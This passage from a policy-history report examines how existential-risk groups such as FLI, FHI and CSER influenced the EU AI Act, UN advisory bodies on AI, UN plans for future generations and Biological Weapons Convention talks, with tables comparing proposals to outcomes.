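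The institutions reached a deal on 8 December after 36 hours of talks, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. Under the final law, developers of all general-purpose models must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
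- publish a summary of the training data.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model has systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and attack.

Most of FLI's July requests have a counterpart in the final Act:

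| FLI's request, July 2023 | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One broad category that includes foundation and generative models | One category, "general-purpose AI models" | Adopted |
| Duties in the law itself, not in later implementing acts | Main duties in the law, details in a code of practice | Mostly adopted |
| No exemption for developers who rule out high-risk uses | Duties on models apply whatever the use | Adopted |
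| Recognition of risks to "society as a whole" | In the definition of systemic risk, but not in the test for high-risk systems | Partly adopted |
| An independent EU body for AI | An AI Office inside the Commission | Weakened |
| The same duties for all general-purpose AI | The strictest duties only for models with systemic risk | Weakened |
| Certification by an outside body before release | Developers evaluate their own models | Ignored |
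| Checks on who customers are and how they use the system | None | Ignored |

### How much was FLI's doing?

FLI's successes look less impressive compared with the texts the Council and Parliament had already proposed. The Council's text had a single broad category. Parliament's text put duties in the law, proposed an AI Office and left out the exemption for developers who ruled out high-risk uses. On each of these points, FLI backed one institution against the other, and that institution might have prevailed without FLI's help.

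The requests that FLI added itself are a better test of its influence. Its requests for outside certification and customer checks both failed. The Act's definition of systemic risk does include the words "society as a whole", and Brakel and Uuk had used that phrase together with "systemic risk". But they had also pointed out that another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already covered such risks, so the drafters could have taken the idea from there. Neither of FLI's two papers proposed a computing threshold.

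FLI also had allies. In April 2023, AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* argued against exempting general-purpose AI, with more than 50 signatories. Its lead authors included Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on existential risk. The Future Society analysed the dangers of the most advanced models and estimated that about ten developers would fall into the top tier. Consumer groups wanted binding rules too. FLI worked on the subject for longer than many of these organisations, but their agreement may have made it more persuasive.

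France proposed adding general-purpose AI to the Council's text six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot explain why it was included. ChatGPT better explains the stricter rules of 2023. Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised EU legislators. Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's main drafter, said that it created "enormous time pressure", according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. This is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts, because FLI and others already had draft articles when ChatGPT became popular.

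FLI's publicity may have influenced the Act more than the articles it proposed. Its call for a pause came in March 2023, while Parliament was still writing its position. That September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in her annual speech to Parliament. The Act's preamble goes further than FLI's proposed articles. It repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase on control and alignment, and it lists models that copy themselves or train other models, a subject close to one the expert group had reduced to a footnote. The shared phrase suggests that these concerns reached the Act through the British summit at least as much as through FLI's work in Brussels.

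Corporate Europe Observatory judged that the large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing the rules that foundation models needed. That verdict came before the December deal, so it needs some revision. Companies avoided outside certification and an automatic high-risk label, and the Act concentrates its strictest duties on the most capable models, as Microsoft had suggested. But the Act still requires a summary of training data, although Google and Microsoft had wanted to drop the disclosure of copyrighted training material. France, Germany and Italy also failed to stop binding rules.

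The EU would probably still have regulated general-purpose AI without FLI, because ChatGPT had made the subject hard to leave out. FLI's counterfactual score might therefore be 10% for the existence of the rules, and plausibly 20% or 25% for getting the subject into the Council's text in 2022, when fewer people were asking for it. These are guesses, and they would change if the French officials who rewrote the article explained why.

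### The code of practice and enforcement

The Act's duties are broad, so the AI Office asked independent experts to write a code of practice explaining how to meet them. Three of their four working groups dealt with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of these, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of another. People close to the centres therefore helped draft the detailed rules, whereas FLI had not been able to help draft the Act itself.

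Companies lobbied on the code too. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 lawmakers who had helped write the Act feared the Commission would weaken it under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, concluded that the companies had secured a much weaker code than was possible, with less protection against bias and social harm.

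The final version of the code, from July 2025, is nevertheless close to the centres' concerns. It singles out four systemic risks for developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It also calls for independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. This is part of what FLI had failed to get into the Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the duties behind it either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

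The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules have therefore reached the last of the five steps, though the Commission has had only a few months to use its powers.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the main duties for general-purpose models in place. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the negotiators also discussed whether the AI Office or national authorities should supervise a product when the same company makes both the product and the model inside it.

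In spring 2026 Anthropic briefed the Commission on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. As a signatory of the code, Anthropic was already in regular contact with the AI Office, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The newsletter also summarises an argument by Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain that the Act gave the AI Office a legal basis to seek oversight of Mythos if Anthropic planned to offer it in the EU, while the UK's AI Security Institute relied on companies' goodwill. But the British institute had published detailed tests of the model within six days, and Farrell wanted the EU to develop similar expertise.

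The AI Office will also decide which risks to pursue first. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that many officials in the Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism and that their focus on catastrophe was gaining influence. Groups with other priorities had less access. In 2023, FLI had asked for civil society to take part in the Office's talks with developers. The Act created an Advisory Forum that would include civil society. Applications closed in September 2025, but seven months later the Commission had not set up the forum, and 35 organisations and researchers wrote to ask when it would.

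## How did catastrophic AI risk fare at the United Nations?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had a formal role in AI policy at the United Nations before it began lobbying on the EU's AI Act. It helped propose a UN advisory body on AI, which its co-founder Jaan Tallinn later joined. In 2024 the body recommended several new UN institutions, and states have since set up two of the most important. But the body's members concentrated on near-term risks and on sharing the benefits of AI more widely. They acknowledged that some people feared extinction but did not say whether they agreed.

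### The Roadmap for Digital Cooperation

In 2019 a panel convened by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made recommendations on digital technology. On AI, it called for audits and human accountability, and opposed letting machines make life-and-death decisions. The UN then invited governments and organisations to "champion" the recommendations and suggest how to carry them out. According to *Global AI governance at the UN*, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the champions for AI were FLI, the governments of France and Finland, UNESCO, the UN's data laboratory Global Pulse, and the office of a special adviser to Guterres. FLI was the only one of the six that was neither a government nor part of the UN.

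The six recommended an advisory body with members from companies, universities and civil society as well as governments. It would help countries build their ability to develop and use AI, include countries that other discussions had left out, and apply AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on poverty, health, education and other problems.

In the United Nations' 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, Guterres accepted the idea and announced that he intended to create such a body. The passages on AI mention autonomous weapons and deepfakes as dangers, but they are mostly about the absence of developing countries from the main forums, the lack of coordination between more than 160 sets of AI principles, and governments' shortage of expertise. They do not mention losing control of AI or a global catastrophe.

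The UN summary *Providing Global Steerage on Artificial Intelligence* lists the body's first two tasks in exactly the words FLI uses on its website. This is weak evidence that FLI wrote them, because FLI published its page later and may have copied the UN. But it shows that FLI was content to support a body whose stated aims did not include preventing a catastrophe. FLI may have wanted to secure a forum that covered AI first and raise its main concern there later.

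Guterres did not convene the body for another three years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was still asking for it in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact*. The Compact was an agreement on technology that UN member states were preparing for the following year. FLI also asked for a panel of experts like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. FLI suggested that if the panel worked, the UN might later design an agency with a mission like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

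FLI published its call for a pause in AI development in the same month, but at the UN it presented AI safety as a way to reach the development goals. It also gathered 41 people from 25 organisations for a joint submission, *GDC submission 25 Stakeholders in the field of Artificial Intelligence*. They agreed on priorities that included fairness, shared prosperity and reducing risks throughout an AI system's life.

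Kingdon's theory fits the creation of the advisory body well. The proposal was more than two years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Guterres acted on it within a year. FLI was the only outside champion, so it can claim a large share of the outsiders' work. Its counterfactual score should be much lower, perhaps 10%, because France, Finland and UNESCO had their own reasons to want a UN forum on AI and could have proposed one without FLI.

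### Who sat on the advisory body

The advisory body, HLAB-AI, began work on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, and had 12 months to finish. Guterres chose 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served as individuals and did not represent their employers.

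Tallinn had the closest ties to the centres of any member. Another member, the Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi, had written a paper on international cooperation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jess Whittlestone, both then at Cambridge, and had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, was also a member, and his office ran the secretariat. FLI had addressed its March submission to him, so the secretariat already knew what FLI wanted.

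Other members had different priorities. Virginia Dignum, who had reportedly opposed the section on long-term risk in the EU's guidelines, again served alongside Tallinn. Abeba Birhane studies bias in AI training data. James Manyika of Google co-chaired the body, and executives from Microsoft and OpenAI were also members.

The body received more than 250 written submissions, including one from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre that studies how to do the most good. With so many, a general similarity between one submission and the final text would be weak evidence of influence. The members also held expert sessions on single subjects, including three on peace and security, two on agriculture, and others on children, gender, health and religion. None had loss of control or catastrophic risk in its title, although participants may have raised these subjects in the peace and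 security sessions.

### Extinction in the interim and final reports

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the United Nations body's interim report of December 2023, included extinction in its discussion of risks. It noted concern that uncontrollable AI "could pose an existential threat to humanity", but added that people disagreed about whether and how to assess such threats. It also said that AI might make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and that "rogue AI escaping control" could not be ruled out. It argued that scientific uncertainty should not stop governments from acting.

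In the final United Nations report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the members moved their mention of extinction to their reflections on institutions. They wrote that during their consultations they had met people who expected boundless benefits from AI and others who feared division, unemployment "and even extinction". A footnote links to the Center for AI Safety's statement. The members did not know which future was more likely, so they chose to focus on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science and grounded in fact".

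| Subject | Interim report, December 2023 | Final report, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | A concern about uncontrollable AI, though a disputed one | A fear that some people expressed in consultations |
| Loss of control | The body could not rule it out | A possible reason to create an international agency |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Possible within about three years | Might become necessary if risks grow more serious |
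| Emergency response | A shared capacity, including "off-switches" | A possible task for a future agency |

The proposals changed as well as the tone. In 2023 the members had suggested a timetable for enforcement and emergency measures, but by 2024 these depended on future events. Still, the final report was more open to considering long-term dangers than the EU's ethics guidelines had been, because the UN body took no position on them and described what might lead it to reconsider.

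The body's classification of risks also left little room for extinction. Its members thought a complete list of AI risks would be a "fool's errand", so they sorted risks by who or what might suffer: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. This helps a government notice, for example, that a chatbot may be more dangerous for children than for adults. It is less useful for a disaster that would kill everyone, because no group is then more vulnerable than another. The categories include autonomous weapons and dangerous uses of chemical, biological and nuclear systems, but not the loss of human control over AI in general.

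### The expert survey

At the body's request, Gill's office surveyed experts from 13 to 25 May 2024. It invited people from its own networks and those of the body's members, then looked for more from regions often left out of discussions of AI. The 348 respondents came from 68 countries. Half were nationals of countries in the UN's Western group, which includes western Europe, the United States, Canada and Australia.

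The survey gave respondents 14 kinds of harm and asked how concerned they were that each would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. The shares who answered "concerned" or "very concerned" included:

| Harm | Share |
|---|---|
| Damage to reliable information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
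| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Harm to workers, such as unemployment | 52% |
| Unintended actions by AI systems, such as escaping human control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions between AI systems | 38% |

Of the 14 harms, only the last two worried fewer than half of the respondents. This gave the body some reason to concentrate on other risks, but it is weak evidence of how respondents viewed extinction. Extinction was not on the list, and the question covered only the 18 months to November 2025, so someone who expected uncontrollable AI in 2030 could truthfully have answered "not concerned". The sample was also not random, since many of those invited already had some connection with the body or with Gill's office.

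Experts from outside the Western group were more concerned about loss of control than Western experts were, although critics often describe it as a worry of rich countries. Non-Western experts gave unintended actions by AI an average score of 3.28 on a scale from one to five, compared with 2.95 from Western experts. Only one of the other 13 harms, inaccurate information from AI in critical fields such as medicine, had a larger gap in the same direction.

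### Why inequality came first

The members based much of their case for a UN role on the countries missing from other efforts. They looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the G7's statement on AI. Seven rich countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group.

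These countries had often been unable to get their own priorities discussed. The United Nations body listed several priorities that the main initiatives had neglected, including access to computing power, training data, discrimination and the use of AI in war. It counted none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters in a developing country, although it admitted that many of them were not well suited to advanced AI. A government that cannot get the computers to train a model will probably care more about getting them than about controlling a superintelligence that someone else might build.

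The body's seven recommendations reflect this:

1. an international scientific panel on AI;
2. a policy dialogue between governments and others, twice a year;
3. an exchange to coordinate technical standards;
4. a network of centres to train people and share computing power and data;
5. a global fund for AI;
6. a framework for the use and exchange of training data;
7. an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

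The fourth, fifth and sixth proposals are mainly about sharing the benefits of AI. The members estimated that helping poorer countries would require an investment of $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated computing time and other help from companies. The scientific panel is the closest to what the existential-risk centres wanted. It would publish a yearly report on what AI can do and on its risks, and extra reports when new dangers emerged.

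The members also worried about "missed uses", the benefits people lose by being too cautious. Their example in the interim report was education. Using AI in schools may threaten children's privacy, but refusing to use it has a downside too, because hundreds of millions of students have no access to good teaching materials. The same reasoning counts against a general pause in AI development, or at least means that anyone proposing one should estimate the benefits lost during the delay. A supporter of a pause could reply that people can recover from a delay of a few years but not from extinction.

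The rules for reaching agreement probably mattered too. The final report represents a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point, so a single member could not block the text, as a determined minority might have done in the EU group. Companies, human rights specialists, governments and Tallinn were all involved, and most members could accept a statement that nobody knew whether AI would end well or badly. But the published text does not attribute passages to particular members, so readers cannot tell how much Tallinn added to the parts on loss of control, or who wanted them shortened.

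### The agency that the body did not recommend

Guterres had asked the members to consider the functions, form and timing of a new international agency for AI. They decided not to recommend one yet. They wrote that nobody had made the case for an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, and that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation.

The members also doubted that the IAEA was a good model. Countries get help with peaceful nuclear technology if they promise not to use it for weapons, and IAEA inspectors check that they keep the promise. This works partly because nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, which make them expensive to build and hard to hide. The members expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. Companies also control much of the most advanced AI, while governments control most nuclear material.

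This is a fair objection to copying the IAEA, but weaker for the most advanced models. Training one takes a very large number of specialised chips, which are costly and easier to find than software. An agency could so monitor the largest data centres even if it could not find every misuse of a small model. The members said that the most advanced systems were arguably the most important to control, and were becoming more expensive.

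Their possible reasons for creating an agency later included the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems, the use of systems that nobody could trace to an owner, and signs of "superintelligence". But they warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. They proposed that experts keep watch, with the scientific panel commissioning research on the question. They did not define the warning signs precisely, and member states would still have to agree that one had appeared before negotiations could begin.

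The United States had wanted the body to propose even less. In its reply to the United Nations interim report, the US government called any new panel, fund or other mechanism "premature" and preferred to strengthen existing organisations. It argued that the IPCC had succeeded because climate scientists already had solid evidence and some consensus. AI researchers, it said, disagreed even about what would count as evidence, so an AI panel would reflect the intuitions of whoever was chosen for it.

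American opposition may help explain why the body did not recommend an agency, but the United States did not dictate the result, since the members still proposed a panel, a fund and an office. The panel would identify where scientists agreed and where they needed to do more research. It could do this without a consensus, although its membership would still affect which dangers it took seriously.

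### From recommendations to institutions

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, together with the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they agreed to create the scientific panel and to hold a global dialogue on AI governance. They did not set up the fund, but asked Guterres to suggest voluntary ways of paying for training and equipment. The General Assembly settled the details of the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The panel has 40 members and must produce a summary report every year, but it may not prescribe policies and does not cover military uses of AI.

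Five civil society coalitions, including the Global Digital Rights Coalition and the Global South Alliance, assessed the dialogue's first meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published at the end of July 2026. They wanted future meetings to be more inclusive and to give more weight to human rights. The advisory body had suggested that its proposed AI office should first help governments discuss safety frameworks and the level of risk at which companies should have to act. Those subjects are much closer to the centres' concerns, but they have to share time with everything else that nearly 200 countries want to discuss.

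The recommended panel and dialogue now exist as official institutions. FLI's request deserves little of the credit for the panel. It came 18 months before the body recommended one, but Canada and France had already announced plans in 2018 for an international AI panel modelled on the IPCC, and the comparison with climate science was common by 2023. Neither institution can restrict what a company or government builds, so their effect on catastrophic risk will depend on whether governments use what they learn.

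People close to the centres had more control over a smaller project. In 2025 Tallinn, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell sat on an expert panel on artificial general intelligence. It reported to the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an advisory group of former Assembly presidents that has no formal power. The panel's report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), recommended a special session of the General Assembly, a global observatory, a certification system, a UN convention, and a study of whether to create an agency. The panel could be much more direct about loss of control than HLAB-AI because it did not have to satisfy 39 people with different priorities, but for the same reason no government had to treat its proposals as the UN's own.

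## How did existential risk enter UN plans for future generations?

Secretary-General António Guterres wrote in a report that humanity had "the power to bring about its own extinction". He proposed an envoy for future generations, regular reports on global risks and a plan for worldwide emergencies. Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) helped with a background paper for the report, but the main ideas for representing future generations were older than FHI. The UN's advisory body on AI, which first met two years after the report, treated extinction as a fear that some people had.

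### Ord in the Human Development Report

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Report, which ranks countries by health and education as well as income. Ord wrote the seven-page *Existential risks to humanity* (2020) for that year's edition. He told the Future of Humanity Institute that he had often used the report when he worked on global poverty. He said the UN already did a lot about individual dangers such as nuclear weapons, but less about existential risk as a whole.

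UNDP published a second piece by him in the 2021/22 edition, *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (2022). In a passage reprinted in *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, he repeated his earlier argument that technology threatens humanity more than nature does, and added that the danger was still growing.

The two invitations let Ord reach development officials who had probably never read an FHI paper. But both pieces appeared under his own name and did not commit UNDP or any government to anything, just as his 2014 chapter for the British chief scientific adviser had not committed ministers.

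### "Our Common Agenda"

In September 2020, governments marked the UN's 75th anniversary by asking Guterres for recommendations. His report, *Our Common Agenda* (United Nations, 2021), covers vaccines, taxation and internet access as well as major risks. The section on major risks takes up only five of the report's 131 paragraphs.

In those five paragraphs Guterres wrote that new technology, climate change and diseases from animals had made "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks" possible. He wanted experts to define these terms better, but did not want governments to wait for the definitions. He appealed to the precautionary principle of environmental law, under which uncertainty about a serious danger does not justify delay. Nobody could know whether the next disaster would be a pandemic, a war, a biological attack or a technology "gone awry", so he wanted preparations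 that would work for any of them.

Six of his proposals concerned future generations or global risks:

- a Special Envoy to represent the people expected to be born over the next century;
- a Declaration on Future Generations, setting out what states owe them;
- a Futures Lab to bring together the UN's work on foresight and assess the long-term effects of its policies;
- a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years;
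- an Emergency Platform that would automatically bring together governments, international banks, companies and experts in any sufficiently large crisis;
- a new role for the Trusteeship Council, a UN body inactive since 1994, as a forum acting for future generations.

### Who advised Guterres

The best evidence of outside advice is *Future Thinking and Future Generations* (Steven and Francuz 2021), a paper that the UN commissioned for the report. In it, Steven and Francuz thank eleven experts and name five members of Guterres's office with whom they discussed their work. The experts include Ord; Sophie Howe, the Welsh commissioner for future generations; Tildy Stokes of the APPG for Future Generations; and UNDP's Pedro Conceição, who led the Human Development Report. This links Ord to the drafters indirectly, through Steven and Francuz, as one of a fairly large group.

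The paper is mostly about population. Steven and Francuz calculated that 85% of the people still to be born this century will live in Africa or Asia, and only 8% in countries that are now rich. They concluded that future generations need better government, education and jobs in poorer countries at least as much as they need special institutions. One sentence of their summary covers non-environmental extreme risks, which they thought the world had neglected. Guterres also wrote that most of the century's remaining births would be in Africa and Asia, so the paper's influence is easier to see in his passages on population than in those on extinction.

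Ord might have influenced the passages on extinction in conversation or through his published work. The grading of risks as extreme, global catastrophic and existential uses the researchers' own terms, and officials are unlikely to have arrived at it independently. Guterres also used the word "long-termism", though it has an ordinary meaning as well as the philosophical one. His annex on the consultations does not name Ord. It describes contributions from governments, invited thinkers and young people, and an online exercise that produced more than 520 proposals from 147 countries. The researchers' counterfactual score for the wording on existential risk might be 40%, but this is a guess.

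The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance can claim much less influence on Guterres's report. It opened in Geneva in spring 2021, only a few months before he finished the report, and his annex does not mention it. The institute grew out of a working group at EA Geneva, an effective altruist organisation, and its founding board included CSER's executive director, Catherine Rhodes, according to the institute.

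In a review of its first year, posted on the EA Forum, the Simon Institute described a "rare window of opportunity" to bring existential risk reduction into international institutions, and asked for about $4 million to cover the period to 2025. In 2023 it ran a workshop on using forecasting in the UN's development work and another, with the UN Futures Lab Network, on new technologies, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. The workshops show that UN staff were willing to work with the institute, but they are not evidence that it changed a policy.

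Ord also tried to influence the proposed declaration on future generations, which Guterres had already put on the UN's agenda. In January 2023 he wrote a policy brief on it, *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations*, with two Oxford colleagues and Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former head of policy planning at the US State Department (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023).

### Sustainable development, Wales and the climate

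Diplomats had been making promises to future generations for half a century. At the 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment, governments accepted a responsibility to protect nature for them. In 1987 a UN commission chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland, Norway's prime minister, defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. Guterres quoted the commission's warning that the living were "rapidly closing the options for future generations".

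The envoy has a similarly long history. Inspired by the American legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss, another of the eleven experts, Malta proposed a guardian for future generations. In 2013 Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, suggested a high commissioner, and Guterres presented his envoy as a development of that idea. He suggested that the declaration build on one that UNESCO adopted in 1997. The idea of UN representatives for future generations was already well established when FHI and the Global Priorities Project recommended it in their 2017 report for Finland.

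One model came from Wales, where a 2015 law created the commissioner's post that Howe held. Guterres recommended such posts to other countries. Climate diplomacy contributed the precautionary principle and a habit of looking decades ahead. Steven and Francuz thought climate change had done more than anything else to make policymakers consider the long term. The political theorist Simon Caney also started from climate change in *Global Climate Governance, Short-Termism, and the Vulnerability of Future Generations* (2022), where he asked how to reform institutions for the sake of future people.

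These older movements had a different emphasis from Ord's. Brundtland's commission was mainly concerned with what kind of world future people would inherit, while Ord worried that there might be no future people. A government could address most of the commission's concern by cutting pollution, saving its forests and repaying its debts, without doing anything about engineered viruses.

Guterres would almost certainly have proposed an envoy and a declaration without the existential-risk centres, so the centres' counterfactual score for those two should be 5% at most. Covid-19 influenced the Emergency Platform more than the centres did, since he presented it as a lesson from the pandemic. The researchers probably added the habit of treating nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and new technology as one category of danger, and of discussing that category alongside future generations.

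### What states agreed in 2024

On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, with the Declaration on Future Generations as an annex. In the Pact, governments acknowledged "rising catastrophic and existential risks", a phrase quoted in *With climate change now at our doors* (2024) by the Club of Rome, which has campaigned on the limits of economic growth since the 1970s. The Club welcomed the acknowledgement but called the commitments superficial. Before the summit, the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former heads of government and other public figures, had published an open letter, *Long view leadership on existential threats*, urging leaders to act on such risks. But Guterres had given governments similar wording three years earlier, so the phrase in the Pact is weak evidence that the letter had any effect.

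The proposals themselves fared unevenly:

| Proposal, 2021 | What states agreed, 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration on Future Generations | Adopted, but not legally binding | Review due in 2028 |
| Special Envoy | States "take note" of the proposal | On hold, without a budget |
| Futures Lab | General promises to use foresight | A network of UN staff |
| Global risk report every five years | No fixed schedule | A first report in 2025 |
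| Emergency Platform with an automatic trigger | A promise to respond better to "complex global shocks", without the trigger | No automatic platform |
| New role for the Trusteeship Council | Not adopted | Still inactive |

Negotiations weakened the envoy and platform proposals the most. In UN documents, states "take note" of a proposal to acknowledge it without endorsing it. Supporters of the envoy wanted someone with real influence, but governments that disliked close oversight resisted giving the post much authority, according to WFM Canada's *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations*. Some governments, including the United Arab Emirates, supported the post. Guterres's single platform became plural "emergency platforms" during the negotiations, according to the Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*.

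### Which states objected

Governments argued over the Declaration for months, but rarely about extinction. On 13 August 2024 the two countries leading the talks, Jamaica and the Netherlands, sent out a third revision and said they would treat it as agreed unless someone objected. *Broken Silence* (Surasky, 2024) lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and several developing countries as objecting, but it also names Britain instead of the Netherlands as a leader of the talks, so its list may also contain errors.

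By Surasky's count, states questioned 11 of the 13 commitments. The disputed paragraphs dealt with women's rights, migration, the role of families, past injustices, medicines and who should pay for climate action. He observed that these were the UN's usual disagreements and had little to do with people not yet born. He also thought the commitments were so general that most would benefit living people just as much.

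One dispute did concern a possible cause of extinction, nuclear weapons. The third revision contained a new commitment to seek "a safer world without nuclear weapons". Egypt later complained that the final Declaration had dropped nuclear disarmament, according to the record of the United Nations' *18th plenary meeting* (2024). Nuclear weapons were Guterres's first example of an existential risk and the danger he had described most plainly, but states removed them from their promises to future generations. Haas's theory would predict this result for nuclear weapons.

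At the summit, Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact, with support from Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. TAG24's *UN adopts pact promising to build "brighter future" for humanity* reported that the Assembly voted by a large majority not to consider the amendment. Two weeks later, Russia rejected parts of the Pact but supported the Declaration "in its entirety".

At the same United Nations meeting, Argentina dissociated itself from all three texts, including the Global Digital Compact. Hungary and Austria objected to the Declaration's language on migration, while Canada regretted that it left out sexual and reproductive health. Britain joined the consensus but stressed that the Declaration was "not a legal document" and could not make anyone liable, probably with claims for colonial reparations in mind. Governments could accept the idea of duties to future generations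 quite easily when nobody could enforce them.

### What exists in late 2026

The UN came close to appointing the envoy. In October 2024 Guy Ryder, the under-secretary-general for policy, said that Guterres would do so "in the coming weeks", according to Tilbury's *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026). In March 2025 Guterres told member states that he would appoint the envoy later that year. But in June the member states' budget committee refused to create the post, and the proposed budget for 2026 left it out, according to Adam Day's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* (United Nations University). The UN's progress page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, attributes the delay to reform and the organisation's finances.

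Money is a plausible reason, because the UN was looking for cuts of about 20% after the United States withdrew funding, but it is unlikely to be the only one. A single envoy costs little by UN standards, and the School of International Futures says in *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait* that philanthropists were prepared to pay for the post. Day, who had also advised on the 2021 background paper, concluded that member states were sceptical of the position itself.

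Cheaper measures made more progress. The Futures Lab Network trains UN staff in foresight, and Guterres has set up a separate Strategic Foresight Network. His office was also asked to find a contact person for future generations in each part of the UN, with a first meeting planned for early 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands lead a Group of Friends, a coalition of governments that presses for action on the Declaration. Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, thinks some of this less visible work may prove as important as an envoy. These networks have reached the last of the five steps, but they can only advise, and most of their members have other jobs.

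In 2028 the General Assembly will review what states have done about the Declaration. The UN was due to start collecting material for that review by 31 March 2026, but its *Paragraph 32(c)* lists this task as "not started".

The European Commission moved faster, adopting a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness in March 2026. It already had a commissioner responsible for the subject, and it presented the strategy as a contribution to the Pact. The strategy would require officials to check how major proposals affect young people, and it covers education, housing, health care, inherited wealth and declining regions. According to Tilbury, none of its three main parts deals with catastrophic risk.

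## What did the researchers add to Biological Weapons Convention talks?

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, promise not to develop, produce, acquire, transfer, stockpile or use biological weapons. By 2017 researchers from FHI and CSER were speaking at its meetings in Geneva. They presented an argument about human extinction and a method for spotting new technologies early, but the main reforms that governments are now negotiating have older origins.

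### The treaty's weak points

The treaty has no formal mechanism for verifying that members comply, as Lentzos wrote in *Statement on Biological Weapons* (2025), a text for a committee of the UN General Assembly. Countries negotiated for years over a protocol that would have added inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

The convention also has very few staff. In 2017 its Implementation Support Unit, which organises meetings and helps members carry out the treaty, had three people and cost less than $1 million a year. The equivalent organisation for chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and a budget of about $77 million. According to a joint statement by non-governmental organisations (NGOs), published in The Trench's *BTWC Meeting 2017* (2017), 82 members, or 46%, owed money that year. The annual meeting could go ahead only because a few others had overpaid.

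Members review the treaty at a conference about every five years and hold smaller meetings in between. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. According to the Arms Control Association's *Experts Debate Biological Weapons Challenges*, the 2016 review conference ended without a programme of work for the following years. Iran was the main objector.

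### A former insider at FHI

Piers Millett knew these problems first-hand. He had worked for the treaty for more than a decade and had been acting head of its support unit, according to the Wilson Center's *Piers Millett*. He then became a senior research fellow at FHI, and NTI later announced him as head of IBBIS, a new international organisation for biosecurity. He knew the delegates and procedures better than FHI's philosophers could have. The other researchers most involved were Cassidy Nelson at FHI, and Catherine Rhodes and Lalitha Sundaram at CSER.

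In December 2017 members met to agree the work programme they had failed to agree the year before. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and CSER held a joint lunchtime event there on "very low probability, very high consequence events", according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Millett chaired it, according to the agenda in FHI's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risk* (2017). His colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie spoke about the cost of preventing extinction, Anders Sandberg of FHI discussed how to predict which people or groups would be most dangerous, and Sundaram presented a survey of emerging technologies.

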